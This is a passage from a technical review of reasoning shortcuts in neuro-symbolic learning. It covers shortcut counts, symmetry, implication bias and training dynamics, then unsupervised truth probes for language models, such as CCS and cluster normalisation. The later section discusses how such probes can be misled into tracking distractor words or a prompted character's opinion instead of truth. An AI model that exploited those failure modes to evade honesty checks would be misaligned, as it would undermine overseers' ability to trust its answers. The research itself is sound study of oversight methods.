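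### Results for eight tasks

Takemura and colleagues applied their method to versions of eight rsbench tasks. The search stopped after 10,000 maps. The last column shows how many outputs the repair algorithm had to fix when names could repeat.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts if names can repeat | Shortcuts if maps are one-to-one | Outputs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
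| Even or odd sums | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Digit equations | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| Coloured shapes | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

The digit tasks are only mildly ambiguous. Forbidding repeated names removes all the shortcuts in two of the tasks and 34 of the 35 in the even or odd sums. In the remaining shortcut, the even digits are misread as in the earlier DeepProbLog experiment (0 as 5, 2 as 7 and so on), and the odd digits take the even names. Labelling two digits is enough to repair the even or odd task even when names can repeat, which supports the view that rules can settle most of what the concepts mean.

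On the coloured shapes and BDD-OIA, the algorithm had to fix every output, so the labels determined everything and the rules contributed nothing. These rows are weaker evidence for the sceptics than they look, because Takemura and colleagues wrote only two to eight training examples by hand for each task without digits, and reduced the coloured shapes from 18 concepts to 8. Adding examples can only remove maps, so a count of 10,000 may be lower on a larger dataset.

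The two failed repairs are also puzzling. Takemura and colleagues connect the failure on SDD-OIA with the hardness of finding the smallest repair, but the algorithm doesn't look for the smallest one. Each round fixes an output that wasn't fixed before, so 21 outputs can't take more than 21 rounds, and the limit was 100. The cause is presumably in the implementation or in how it represents these tasks. (On CLE4EVR, choosing the outputs at random succeeded in 80% of runs, after fixing about seven of the eight.)

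### Symmetry when concepts have different values

Takemura and colleagues describe shortcuts partly through symmetries, which they define by applying one renaming to every output. This works for digits because every image draws on the same ten names. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found a problem with using this definition for the tasks without digits, since a single renaming doesn't work when one output is a colour and another is a shape.

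In the standard version of CLE4EVR, a scene has two objects, each with one of two colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes. The rule depends on whether the objects match in colour, shape and material. Ignoring size, there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 ways to describe two matching objects. Xu asks how many pairs of these descriptions a symmetry can connect, and calls the other pairs unexplained.

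A suitable definition lets each attribute be renamed separately. Swapping the two colours, rearranging the three shapes and swapping the two materials gives 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 renamings. All of them preserve the rule, and any of the 12 descriptions can be turned into any other by one of them, so 0% of pairs are unexplained.

One could force the original definition onto this task by numbering each attribute's values and applying a single renaming of 0, 1 and 2 to all of them. Colours and materials have no value 2, so the only valid renaming that changes anything swaps 0 and 1 everywhere. It exchanges red with blue, rubber with metal and cube with star at the same time, which connects the 12 descriptions in six pairs. The other 60 of the 66 possible pairs, or 90.91%, then count as unexplained. Listing the shapes in a different order in the configuration file changes which shape stays fixed, although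 the rule is the same.

The correction concerns the symmetry analysis, which gives a meaningless answer if one converts the different attributes into a single list of names in the most obvious way. Xu doesn't claim that the published counts for these tasks are wrong, because Takemura and colleagues didn't fully describe how they did the conversion.

Ambiguity remains despite the corrected figure of 0%, because the alternatives "explained by symmetry" are relabellings of one another, and every one still fits. CLE4EVR has 12 matching descriptions under either definition. Its rule depends only on whether things are the same or different, as in Sudoku, so it can't distinguish red from blue. If one network processes both objects, 23 of the 24 renamings are shortcuts that no amount of data would expose.

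The distinction is still useful for deciding what to label. When the alternatives are all relabellings and the network has sorted the values correctly, labelling two objects with different shapes is enough to name every colour, shape and material in CLE4EVR. For the coloured shapes, Xu found that 82% of pairs remain unexplained even under the suitable definition. In that task, two of three objects have to match. Renaming colours can't turn a scene where the first two match into one where the first and third match, so correct colour names wouldn't fix a network that mixes up the objects.

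### What the driving rules leave open

Xu also analysed the full rules that rsbench uses for both driving tasks, rather than a few examples. The rules contain 20 independent yes-or-no concepts, since the 21st, a clear road, just means that there is no car, person, rider or other obstacle. The 1,048,576 possible combinations of these concepts lead to only eight different sets of actions, which serve as labels. The label "stop, with no turns allowed" fits 812,250 combinations. The most informative label, which allows driving forward and turning either way, still fits 294. Excluding impossible scenes, such as those where a light is both red and green, reduces these numbers by factors of 2.6 to 6.7.

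Many combinations of concepts can give the same label without making the concepts ambiguous, as the addition task showed. But the driving rules leave the concepts ambiguous even when the network has a separate detector for each one.

Some of the ambiguity comes from a concept called `follow`, which stands for following other traffic. The rules allow the car to drive forward if the light is green, it is following traffic, or the road is clear. But whenever the car doesn't have to stop, the road is already clear, so `follow` never changes the decision, whatever its detector responds to.

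The concepts for obstacles are more worrying. Cars, people, riders and other obstacles all affect the actions in the same single way, since any of them makes the car stop. Their four names can therefore be exchanged in 4! = 24 ways without changing the action in any scene. Xu's symmetries don't include these exchanges, because those symmetries rename the values of a single concept. A network trained on these rules could call every person a car, and no driving record with these labels would reveal the error.

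This is the clearest evidence for the sceptics, because it doesn't depend on the training data or the type of network. But it comes from a benchmark, and a company's own rules might distinguish people from cars, for example by requiring more distance from people.

### Adding rules or tasks

An engineer who finds such an ambiguity can try to add a rule that treats the concepts differently, like the earlier rule about red and green lights. This isn't possible for addition because its rule is already complete.

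The alternative is to train the same extractor on several tasks, so that its concepts have to satisfy all the rules at once. The sums 4+5=9 and 3+2=5 left 60 possible readings of the four digits. The table shows how many remain if each pair of images has additional labels.

| Labels for each pair | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 5 × 3 = 15 |
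| Sum and product | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| All three | 1 |

Combining the sum with the product leaves four readings, although Marconato and colleagues recommend it and state that it leaves only the intended one. Two digits with a sum of 9 and a product of 20 must be 4 and 5, but swapping them changes neither label, and the same is true of 3 and 2. No task that ignores the order of the digits could separate the four readings using these two pairs. The comparison depends on the order, so it removes the last three shortcuts.

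The ambulance rule can do the same for the simplified driving task. Suppose the training data include both ordinary and emergency driving, with every combination of pedestrians and red lights in each, and the extractor reads a scene the same way in both. An empty road always means "go", and any scene with a pedestrian always means "stop". A red light alone means "stop" in ordinary driving and "go" in an emergency. The number of maps that preserve the labels falls from 27 to 4. In all four, the network detects pedestrians correctly and can be wrong about a red light only when a pedestrian is present. Training on emergency driving as well can therefore prevent the dangerous mistake, if records of such driving are available.

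Such records may be expensive, and it isn't always obvious which extra task would help. There is also little experimental evidence. Marconato and colleagues' overview of remedies covers four kinds of task. It lists no tests of rule editing, and it lists tests of training on several tasks only for digit sums.

### Measuring a deployed rule set

None of these counts comes from a system in everyday use. To get a count for such a system, researchers would need its rules, a list of its concepts, a description of which concepts the network reads separately, and a sample of its training data. The main obstacle is that nobody has labelled which combinations of concepts occur in the data, and the count depends on them.

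Two searches could get around this. The first would include every physically possible combination, as if all of them occurred in the data. If a wrong grounding survives this search, like the exchange of people and cars in the driving rules, more data of the same kind could never remove it. The second would use only the combinations that people have confirmed in a labelled sample. If no wrong grounding survives this search, the rules and data are sufficient, because further examples can't add wrong groundings.

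The results should list the concepts on which the surviving groundings disagree, because the number of groundings is a poor measure of the danger. A million groundings that differ only on `follow` would do less harm than two that disagree about pedestrians.

If the rules are too complex to search, Marconato and colleagues suggest training several networks until they predict the labels accurately, then comparing their concepts. If two networks get every label right but disagree about a concept, the task is ambiguous. Agreement is only weak evidence that the task is unambiguous, because the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

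The optimists would be right in practice if the search with confirmed combinations usually found no wrong grounding for the concepts people rely on. If wrong groundings of those concepts usually remained possible even with every possible combination in the data, the sceptics would be right.

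## Which of the permitted meanings training selects

A search can list the groundings that a rule set permits, but each trained network learns only one of them. The practical danger from shortcuts, the unintended groundings, therefore depends more on how often training settles on one than on how many the rules permit.

A new network has random weights, so it slightly prefers some readings of an image to others for no good reason. The label likelihood then enlarges these preferences. For any reading $c$ that fits the label,

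$$\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x; K)}{\partial \log p(c \mid x)} = \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(y \mid x; K)},$$

so each reading gets a push in proportion to its share of the total. If two readings fit and start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the first gets 60% of the push. Its lead grows until the label is certain, and then training stops with the lead in place. The order of the examples can matter for the same reason, because early examples may create a lead that later ones enlarge. Abductive learning goes further by picking one reading and training on it as if it were true. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* describes the result as a "vicious cycle", in which a wrong pick makes the same pick more likely next time.

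### Even odds and lopsided odds

When two groundings are mirror images under the rules, chance determines which one a network learns. Suppose a network's initial weights lead it to swap pedestrians and red lights in the driving task. If we exchange the initial weights that feed the two outputs, the same training on the same images produces the correct network. Both starting points are equally likely, so on average, half the networks that learn one of these two groundings will learn the swap. This fits the XOR experiment by van Krieken and colleagues, in which 11 of 20 networks swapped the digits. Training more networks and taking the most common answer wouldn't help identify the correct grounding.

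Most shortcuts aren't mirror images of the correct grounding, and training can then be much more likely to find one than the other. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* reports results for 30 networks per system, each trained from a different seed and kept only if its labels were nearly perfect. On three-bit XOR, with an extractor that sees all the bits together, every network learned a shortcut. On digit addition, with an extractor that reads both digits together, shortcuts appeared in 96.7% of the networks trained with DeepProbLog, 82.9% of those trained with the semantic loss, and all of those trained with Logic Tensor Networks. About $5 \times 10^{78}$ groundings fit the addition task, so if training picked among them evenly, it would almost certainly never find the correct one. With the semantic loss, about one in six networks found it. Training presumably favours the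 correct map because it is much simpler than most of the others.

On sums of two even or two odd digits, training seems to work against the intended grounding. If the extractor reads each digit separately, the even sums allow six readings of the even digits, one of which is right. Across ten runs each, the three systems had average concept scores of 0.1% to 0.3%. If a single run had read the even digits correctly, its system's average would have been around 5%, so all 30 runs were probably wrong. If the six readings were equally likely, that would happen only 0.4% of the time.

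One possible reason, not yet tested directly, is that training favours readings that split each sum evenly. An untrained network responds similarly to all images, so a sum of 10 at first pulls both images towards the same middling values. The most even of the six readings turns 0+6 into 2+4, 4+6 into 6+4, 2+8 into 4+6 and 4+8 into 6+6. The intended reading is among the least even. The two most even readings use only three values, while the others use four or five. Andolfi and Giunchiglia measured a collapse of 0.70 on this task for all three systems with a reconstruction loss, which is the score of a network that uses three of the ten values.

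The form of the loss matters too. In another experiment in the same paper, the training data contained only three different pairs of digits, labelled with their products. Over ten runs, DeepProbLog's concept score was 37.6% with a standard deviation of 0.2, while Logic Tensor Networks scored 78.1% with a standard deviation of 0.4. Each system's score barely varied between runs, so the choice of system mattered far more than the seed.

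### Making a rule true by rejecting its premise

Many rules have the form "if P then Q", and such a rule is also true whenever P is false. If the network gives P the probability $p$ and Q the probability $q$, the product version of fuzzy logic scores the rule as

$$S = 1 - p(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial p} = -(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial q} = p.$$

At $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, the score is 0.55. Lowering $p$ increases the score at a rate of 0.9, while raising $q$ increases it at a rate of only 0.5. The network therefore learns to reject P faster than it learns to recognise Q.

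The gap is wider in practice because training adjusts weights rather than probabilities. If each probability comes from its own sigmoid output, the slopes are multiplied by $p(1-p) = 0.25$ and $q(1-q) = 0.09$, which gives 0.225 and 0.045. In general, the ratio of the two slopes is $(1-p)/q$, which is 5 to 1 here. Training therefore mainly lowers $p$ whenever $p + q$ is below 1.

He, Dai and Li (2022) call this *implication bias* in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, and show that images unrelated to the rule make it worse. They used data with four colours and four shapes, in which all circles, and only circles, were blue. The network had labels for the shapes and a rule about blue circles. It recognised colours correctly at first, but after training on the rule it no longer called anything blue. When the rule was "circles are blue", it also got shapes wrong,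 despite the labels.

A green square shows why. If the network gives it a probability of 0.1 for "circle" and 0.05 for "blue", the rule's score is already 0.905, but the slope for lowering "circle" is still 0.95. Most of the images were like this, and their small effects added up. He and colleagues proposed ignoring images with a loss below some threshold, or squaring the loss so that such images count for less. Both improved results, especially with incomplete rules or few labels. But they only change how much each image counts. For any one image, the slope for lowering $p$ is still as large as before relative to the slope for raising $q$.

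An early attempt to change the balance itself came from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, work that first appeared in 2023. They removed the labels from all handwritten 6s and added the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. Existing methods satisfied the rule by learning not to see 9s in the rotated images. Their method gives "not P" and "Q" separate weights, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, which add up to 1, and trains on

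$$\min_{\tau_1,\tau_2}\; \tau_1\,\mathrm{cost}(\neg P) + \tau_2\,\mathrm{cost}(Q).$$

The weights change gradually during training. A plain minimum would train only the option that started closer to true, so the result would depend heavily on the initial weights. The network reached 98.8% accuracy on the 6s, about the same as with labels. Marconato and colleagues objected in 2023 that this approach spreads probability over everything that satisfies the rules, including wrong meanings.

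In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) repeated the test with several systems, using 10,000 training examples and averaging the results over ten runs. Their own method uses *one-to-one grounding*, in which each network output corresponds to exactly one logical statement. The table shows the results for test images of 6.

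| System | Rotated 6 not read as 9 | 6 read as 6 | Accuracy on all digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no rule | 33.0% | 0.0% | 88.4% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0.0% | 87.2% |
| Semantic loss | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6% | 7.8% | 60.5% |
| NeurASP | 98.8% | 0.0% | 87.6% |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 96.9% | 0.0% | 83.5% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
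| One-to-one grounding | 77.7% | 92.3% | 96.7% |

(NeurASP and DeepStochLog are two other systems that combine networks with logic programs.)

The first two rows show the rejection of P most clearly. Without the rule, the network classified 67% of the rotated 6s as 9s, which is the classification the rule required. With the rule, DeepProbLog classified only about 6% of them as 9s and still recognised no 6s. Li and colleagues' method also failed completely here, although it had scored 98.8% earlier, so its success may depend heavily on the training setup.

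Takemura and Inoue argue that their method works because it forces each output close to 0 or 1, so that the network has to settle on one digit. But NeurASP also has explicit grounding and failed, while DeepStochLog succeeded without it, so they conclude that grounding isn't enough and that the optimisation method also matters. Another possible reason is that their loss measures how far "if P then Q" is broken as $\max(0,\, p - q)$, which has the same slope for lowering $p$ as for raising $q$. With sigmoid outputs, the ratio in the example above falls from 5 to about 2.8. The method was much less reliable in other tests, recognising 65.6% of 9s when 9 was the unlabelled digit, and only 42.4% of 6s and 19.4% of 9s on a different set of handwriting.

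They also tested the digits 0 to 4 with the sums 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4, which permit three readings of the digits. One-to-one grounding and NeurASP both read about 41% of the digits correctly, which is the share of 0s and 1s in the test images. Apparently neither method learned the intended reading of 2, 3 and 4 in any run. This would fit a preference for even splits, since one of the shortcuts reads 2+4 as 3+3. Adding 0+2=2 leaves only the intended reading, and accuracy rose to 97% for NeurASP but 68% for one-to-one grounding. Logic Tensor Networks stayed at 19%, the accuracy a network gets by giving every image the same label.

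Two discrepancies call for some caution about these figures. One of the printed constraints requires a sum of 5 to be a 2 followed by a 3, which would reveal the digits directly, but the score of 41% suggests that the actual program allowed other pairs. DeepProbLog scored 0.2%, although earlier researchers had measured about 43% for it on the same sums.

### Mistakes that leave the label right

Xu looked for where trained networks make errors that the label can't reveal. The networks learned digits from either sums or products, using the semantic loss and 6,000 random pairs of images, and each network read both images in a pair. Ten seeds for each task gave 20 networks, which all read the same 2,000 new pairs, 20 for every combination of digits.

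Xu counts it as a shortcut whenever a network misreads a pair of digits but gets the right label. This definition is looser than the one used so far, since it includes single mistakes by networks that usually read digits correctly. The table also includes a control in which each position had its own network.

| Task | Networks | Both digits right | Wrong digits, right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
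| Sum | shared | 19,353 | 0 | 647 |
| Product | shared | 19,398 | 94 | 508 |
| Sum | separate | 19,312 | 1 | 687 |
| Product | separate | 19,264 | 101 | 635 |

All 94 shortcuts occurred when the true product was 0. In 66 of them, the network recognised the zero but misread the other digit as a different non-zero digit, for example reading 7×0 as 2×0. In another 26, it misread the other digit as a second zero. In the last two, both digits were zeros and the network misread one of them.

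The loss explains why training leaves these errors alone. The probability of a product of 0 is

$$P(0) = 1 - (1-a)(1-b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities that the first and second images show a zero. If $a$ is 0.99, the label is at least 99% certain whatever the second image shows, and the slope for $b$ is only 0.01. Zero is the *absorbing value* of multiplication, because it fixes the result regardless of the other number.

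With separate networks, all 101 product shortcuts also involved a product of 0. Xu had predicted no shortcuts for sums, and the only one found was a 2 and a 7 read as a 7 and a 2.

Xu then moved the absorbing value by relabelling the digits inside the multiplication rule, so that 7 combined with any digit gives 7. When Xu retrained with ten seeds, all 33 shortcuts occurred where the result was 7 rather than 0. Their location therefore depends on the rule, not on the shape of a zero. But the total fell from 94 to 33, so the number of shortcuts must also depend on something else.

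To see how much of this was due to training, Xu simulated networks that made mistakes independently on the two images, at the same rates as the real ones. In the simulation, 99.9% of the shortcuts also involved a product of 0, because a single mistake can leave a product of 0 unchanged, while any other product stays the same only if two mistakes cancel out, such as reading 3×4 as 2×6. The real networks made 9.4 shortcuts per seed, compared with 6.2 in the simulation, and they made more in all ten seeds. Training could explain only this excess, and Xu notes that the excess might have other causes, such as error rates that vary with the context.

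Twelve other labels were also ambiguous for a shared network under Xu's symmetry analysis: the even sums from 2 to 16 and the products 4, 9, 16 and 36. A sum of 2, for instance, could be 1+1 or 0+2. None produced a shortcut in 12,000 readings, and none did with separate networks either. This is weaker evidence than it seems that training avoids wrong meanings, because each label is ambiguous only when taken alone. The full set of sums or products permits a shared network just one interpretation of the digits, so Xu's experiments did not test which grounding training selects when several fit all the data.

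Two attempts to reduce the errors failed. An entropy penalty on the undetermined digit left 95 shortcuts, compared with 93 without it. Labelling the digits in a quarter of the pairs whose product is 0 left 101, compared with 94 without the labels. Xu's explanation is that a shared network already learns each digit from the 90% of its pairs in which the other digit isn't zero.

The results were very different for the CLE4EVR rule about matching objects, which does leave meaning open. Xu trained 20 networks on this rule, using very noisy artificial inputs. On 30,000 matching pairs, the networks made 20,223 errors that preserved the label. All of these errors were relabellings permitted by the rule's symmetries, but they had to be, because those symmetries connect all the matching descriptions. This result therefore checks the calculation but isn't evidence of which relabelling training tends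 to produce.

### Changing the path of training

Some remedies keep the rules unchanged and try to steer training away from bad early choices. On the dashcam task in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, an entropy loss raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4% to 48.1%, while full concept labels gave about 60%. The entropy loss also reduced the standard deviation across ten runs from 6.2 to 0.3, so the results depended much less on the seed.

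With smoothing, training takes longer to settle on one reading. *Softened Symbol Grounding for Neuro-symbolic Systems* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) spreads the training target over the readings that satisfy the rules and gradually concentrates it on one. In the weighting that Galván-López and colleagues use, a higher $\gamma$ spreads the target more evenly. With $\gamma = 2$, readings with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.06 get weights of 0.69 and 0.31, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ they get 0.96 and 0.04. If $\gamma$ starts high, later examples can still reverse a lead that one reading gained by chance. Smoothing can't help when no example favours either reading, as with the even or odd sums, where this kind of search failed without labelled images.

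*Curriculum Abductive Learning* groups rules that depend on one another and introduces the groups in stages, starting with the simpler ones. Training moves to the next stage once the network recognises every concept in the current one better than chance. The early stages involve fewer concepts, so there are fewer explanations to choose from. With all ten digits in use, a two-digit addition with the answer 86 has 87 possible explanations. On a chess task, the curriculum raised accuracy from 73.8% to 86.8% and cut training from 4,560 rounds to 2,553. On one-digit addition with 16 symbols, it raised accuracy only from 60.9% to 63.0%. But each stage uses only examples whose true concepts belong to it. Choosing those examples seems to require knowing what the images show, so some of the gain may come from that knowledge.

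*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that optimisation can decide whether a network learns the right concepts. The networks had to recognise objects such as walls, lava and doors in images from simple grid games. They had the complete rules of each game, but their only labels indicated whether certain events, such as the player reaching the goal, had happened at some point in a sequence of moves.

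With the product version of fuzzy logic, the networks identified the concepts almost perfectly. With the Gödel version, which takes the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", the average concept score in the harder game was only 0.18 out of 1, even with the most data. The rules and data were the same. Both versions are fuzzy, so these results don't compare fuzzy training with strictly true-or-false training. The Gödel version probably did worse because a minimum or maximum passes the correction to only one of its inputs.

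The product version also needed two changes to training. Under one rule, if the player moves right but stays in the same cell, the next cell contains a wall. A network can satisfy this rule by never recognising the player. Andreoni and colleagues therefore prevented the rule from changing the concepts in its premise, which removes the slope for lowering $p$. They also added an entropy term that stops concepts from settling near 0 or 1 too early, and phased it out during the first half of training.

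Without the block on the premise, the average concept score in the harder game fell from 1.00 to 0.25, and without the entropy term it fell to 0.63. In the easier game, Ice Slider, seven of ten seeds still satisfied the rules without the entropy term, and all seven had perfect concepts. The other three got stuck with visibly worse losses, unlike true reasoning shortcuts, so an engineer could have discarded them without any concept labels.

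### Separating the starting point from the rules

Most of these experiments can't separate the effects of the things a seed changes. In Xu's, for example, a new seed changed the initial weights, the sampled pairs and the order of the examples together. A better experiment would use a task with a short, complete list of permitted readings, such as sums of the digits 0 to 4, which have three. Researchers could train networks from 50 sets of initial weights, using the same ten orderings of the same examples for each set, and record which reading each of the 500 networks learned. If the initial weights determine the reading, networks that start with the same weights should agree across orderings, while those that start with different weights should often disagree. If the rules and data favour one reading, nearly all 500 networks should learn it.

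The next step would be to repeat the experiment with the same 50 sets of weights and different sums. Replacing 2+4=6 with 3+4=7, for example, would allow 2, 3 and 4 to be read either as intended or as 1, 4 and 3. The intended reading would then split the sums more evenly. If training tends toward even splits, most of the networks should switch to the correct digits.

Researchers could also train separate networks briefly on digits labelled according to each of the three readings that the original sums allow, then continue training on the sums alone. The number of labelled images a network needed to keep its reading would measure how strongly training favours that reading. If a wrong reading needed only a few labelled images but the correct one needed hundreds, the bias would come from the rules, the data and the loss, and better initial weights would do little to remove it.

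## Consistency tests for truth inside language models

The networks discussed so far have an output for each concept, named before training, but a language model has no output named "true". It learns to predict text, and human writing contains many mistakes. A model may therefore produce a false sentence even when its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, contain enough information to reject that sentence. If researchers could read truth from the activations, they could check a model's answers to questions that are too hard for people. Nobody has labels for those questions, so researchers have tried to find truth by using the fact that true statements must be consistent with one another.

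### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the best-known method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. The only rule is that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. CCS has five steps:

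1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For "Are cats mammals?", the first version is true and the second is false.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last word, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".
4. Train a probe that turns each normalised activation $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a probability, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top\tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
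5. Answer each question by averaging $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$, and choose "Yes" if the result is above one half.

The third step is there because the most obvious difference between the two versions is the last word. After the subtraction, the average difference between the versions is zero, so a linear probe like this one can't favour "Yes" on every training question.

With $n$ questions, the training loss is

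$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[p(x_i^+) + p(x_i^-) - 1\Big]^2 + \min\big\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\big\}^2.$$

The first term penalises pairs whose probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give 0.

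A probe that gives 1 to every false statement and 0 to every true one also has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of the better of the two readings, so a useless probe scores at least 50%. They also described a way to choose between the readings without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The false side is the one where the probe puts this new statement.

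Swapping true and false is a symmetry of "not", but "and" breaks it, so a test that includes "and" can distinguish true from false. This works because "and" already has a fixed meaning. If we could also exchange "and" with "or", every law of logic would still hold, much as Putnam's sums still held after a change to "+".

CCS looked promising in 2022. It was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both answers were equally common, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS also seemed to resist misleading text. When Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But they found that correct answers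 in the same place had a similar effect, so the strange format, rather than the falsehoods, may have caused the drop.

Their explanation for the success was that few other features in a language model would be as consistent as truth.

### Any yes-or-no property can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that this explanation fails. Let $h(q)$ be any property of a question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Define a probe by $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Its loss on each question is

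$$\big[h(q) + 1 - h(q) - 1\big]^2 + \min\{h(q),\, 1-h(q)\}^2 = 0.$$

The probe answers "Yes" whenever the number of letters is even, and its two probabilities are always confident and consistent. Ten questions have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of answers, and a probe with zero loss exists for every one of them. CCS is less constrained than the rule-based systems that learn reasoning shortcuts, because those systems must still predict the correct labels and CCS uses no labels.

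The calculation doesn't show that training will find such a probe. A linear probe can use only what the activations make easily available, and truth might be the only suitable property there. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added a competing property. They asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. They then trained 50 probes from different random starting points.

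CCS usually classified the reviews correctly without the extra words. With them, its accuracy fell to about 50%, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. A probe trained with labels could still find the right answer in the activations.

A probe that detected only the word "Banana" would give both versions of a question a probability of 1, because the word appears in both, and would receive the maximum penalty. But Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that language models also seem to represent combinations of features, such as "positive with Banana, or negative with Shed". This combination is true of exactly one version of every question, so it satisfies the loss as well as truth does.

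In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used prompts that were closer to real text. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and stated a randomly chosen opinion as hers. Most of the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the content of the review. A model further trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

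In a third experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the question itself. The prompt described her as disliking capitalism and giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would give for texts about companies, and correct answers for all other texts.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation for the results with explicit opinions. A probe could detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, without tracking what anyone believes. The company experiment is harder to explain this way because it has no stated opinion to match.

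CCS sometimes fails even when researchers have not planted a competing feature. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested it on LLaMA 30b with simple factual sentences and their negations. The losses were very low, from 0.003 to 0.013, but accuracy was 50% to 57%. The probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not". In the last layer, its average probability was 0.97 for ordinary sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, although only about half of each were true.

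Normalisation should have prevented this, but the probe in these figures had a hidden layer, so it could use differences between the two groups that subtracting their averages does not remove. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar failures with other settings.

Training probes on labelled true and false sentences didn't solve the problem either. These probes were 81–83% accurate on new scientific facts but only 37–41% accurate on negated facts, which is worse than guessing.

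### Clustering does most of the work

If consistency can't single out truth, something else must explain why CCS often found it. Burns and colleagues had already tried a method without a consistency loss. They subtracted the two normalised activations in each pair and found the top principal component, the direction in which these differences vary most. Splitting the questions along this direction gave an accuracy of 70.1%, about one point below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues later found that the two methods agree on individual questions more often than their accuracy alone would explain.

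Laurito and colleagues show why the methods are so similar. Choose any direction, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of a pair's two activations along it. Normalisation makes the averages of $X$ and $Y$ zero, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] + \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[XY].$$

The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, which lets a probe give confident answers. The last term adds to the variance when the two activations lie on opposite sides of zero, which lets the probe give consistent answers. Searching for confident and consistent answers is therefore much like searching for the direction in which the pairs differ most. CCS finds truth when truth is the most prominent difference, and otherwise tends to find whatever other difference is most prominent. This supports the earlier view that logical rules need clusters to help fix what a concept means.

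Laurito and colleagues used the same idea to repair the method. They first average the two activations in each pair. Every pair has one true and one false version, so truth mostly cancels out in this average, while "Banana" and "Shed" remain. Clustering the averages therefore sorts the pairs by the distracting word. They then normalise each cluster separately. Within the "Banana" cluster, the combination "positive with Banana" has the same value in every positive version, so subtracting the average of the positive versions removes it.

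The table shows accuracy on film reviews with the model Mistral-7B.

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | Top component | Top component with cluster normalisation | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The repair works well against random words. It helped CCS against Alice's opinion but barely changed the simpler method. The distraction was weaker here than in the original experiments, and only a few of the Mistral probes tracked Alice's opinion.

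Cluster normalisation doesn't separate what a model "knows" from the knowledge of a character it is imitating. Laurito and colleagues tested this with an introduction about a Professor Smith, who researches every claim carefully and avoids common myths. The introduction raised the accuracy of CCS from 66% to 76%, and the figures were almost the same with cluster normalisation. If CCS read a fixed store of knowledge, the introduction shouldn't have changed the answers.

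### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, combined a logical check with a much more demanding requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels for a whole set of examples and then trains the model on those labels. It favours sets in which the model can predict each label from all the others. For a labelled set $D$, the score is

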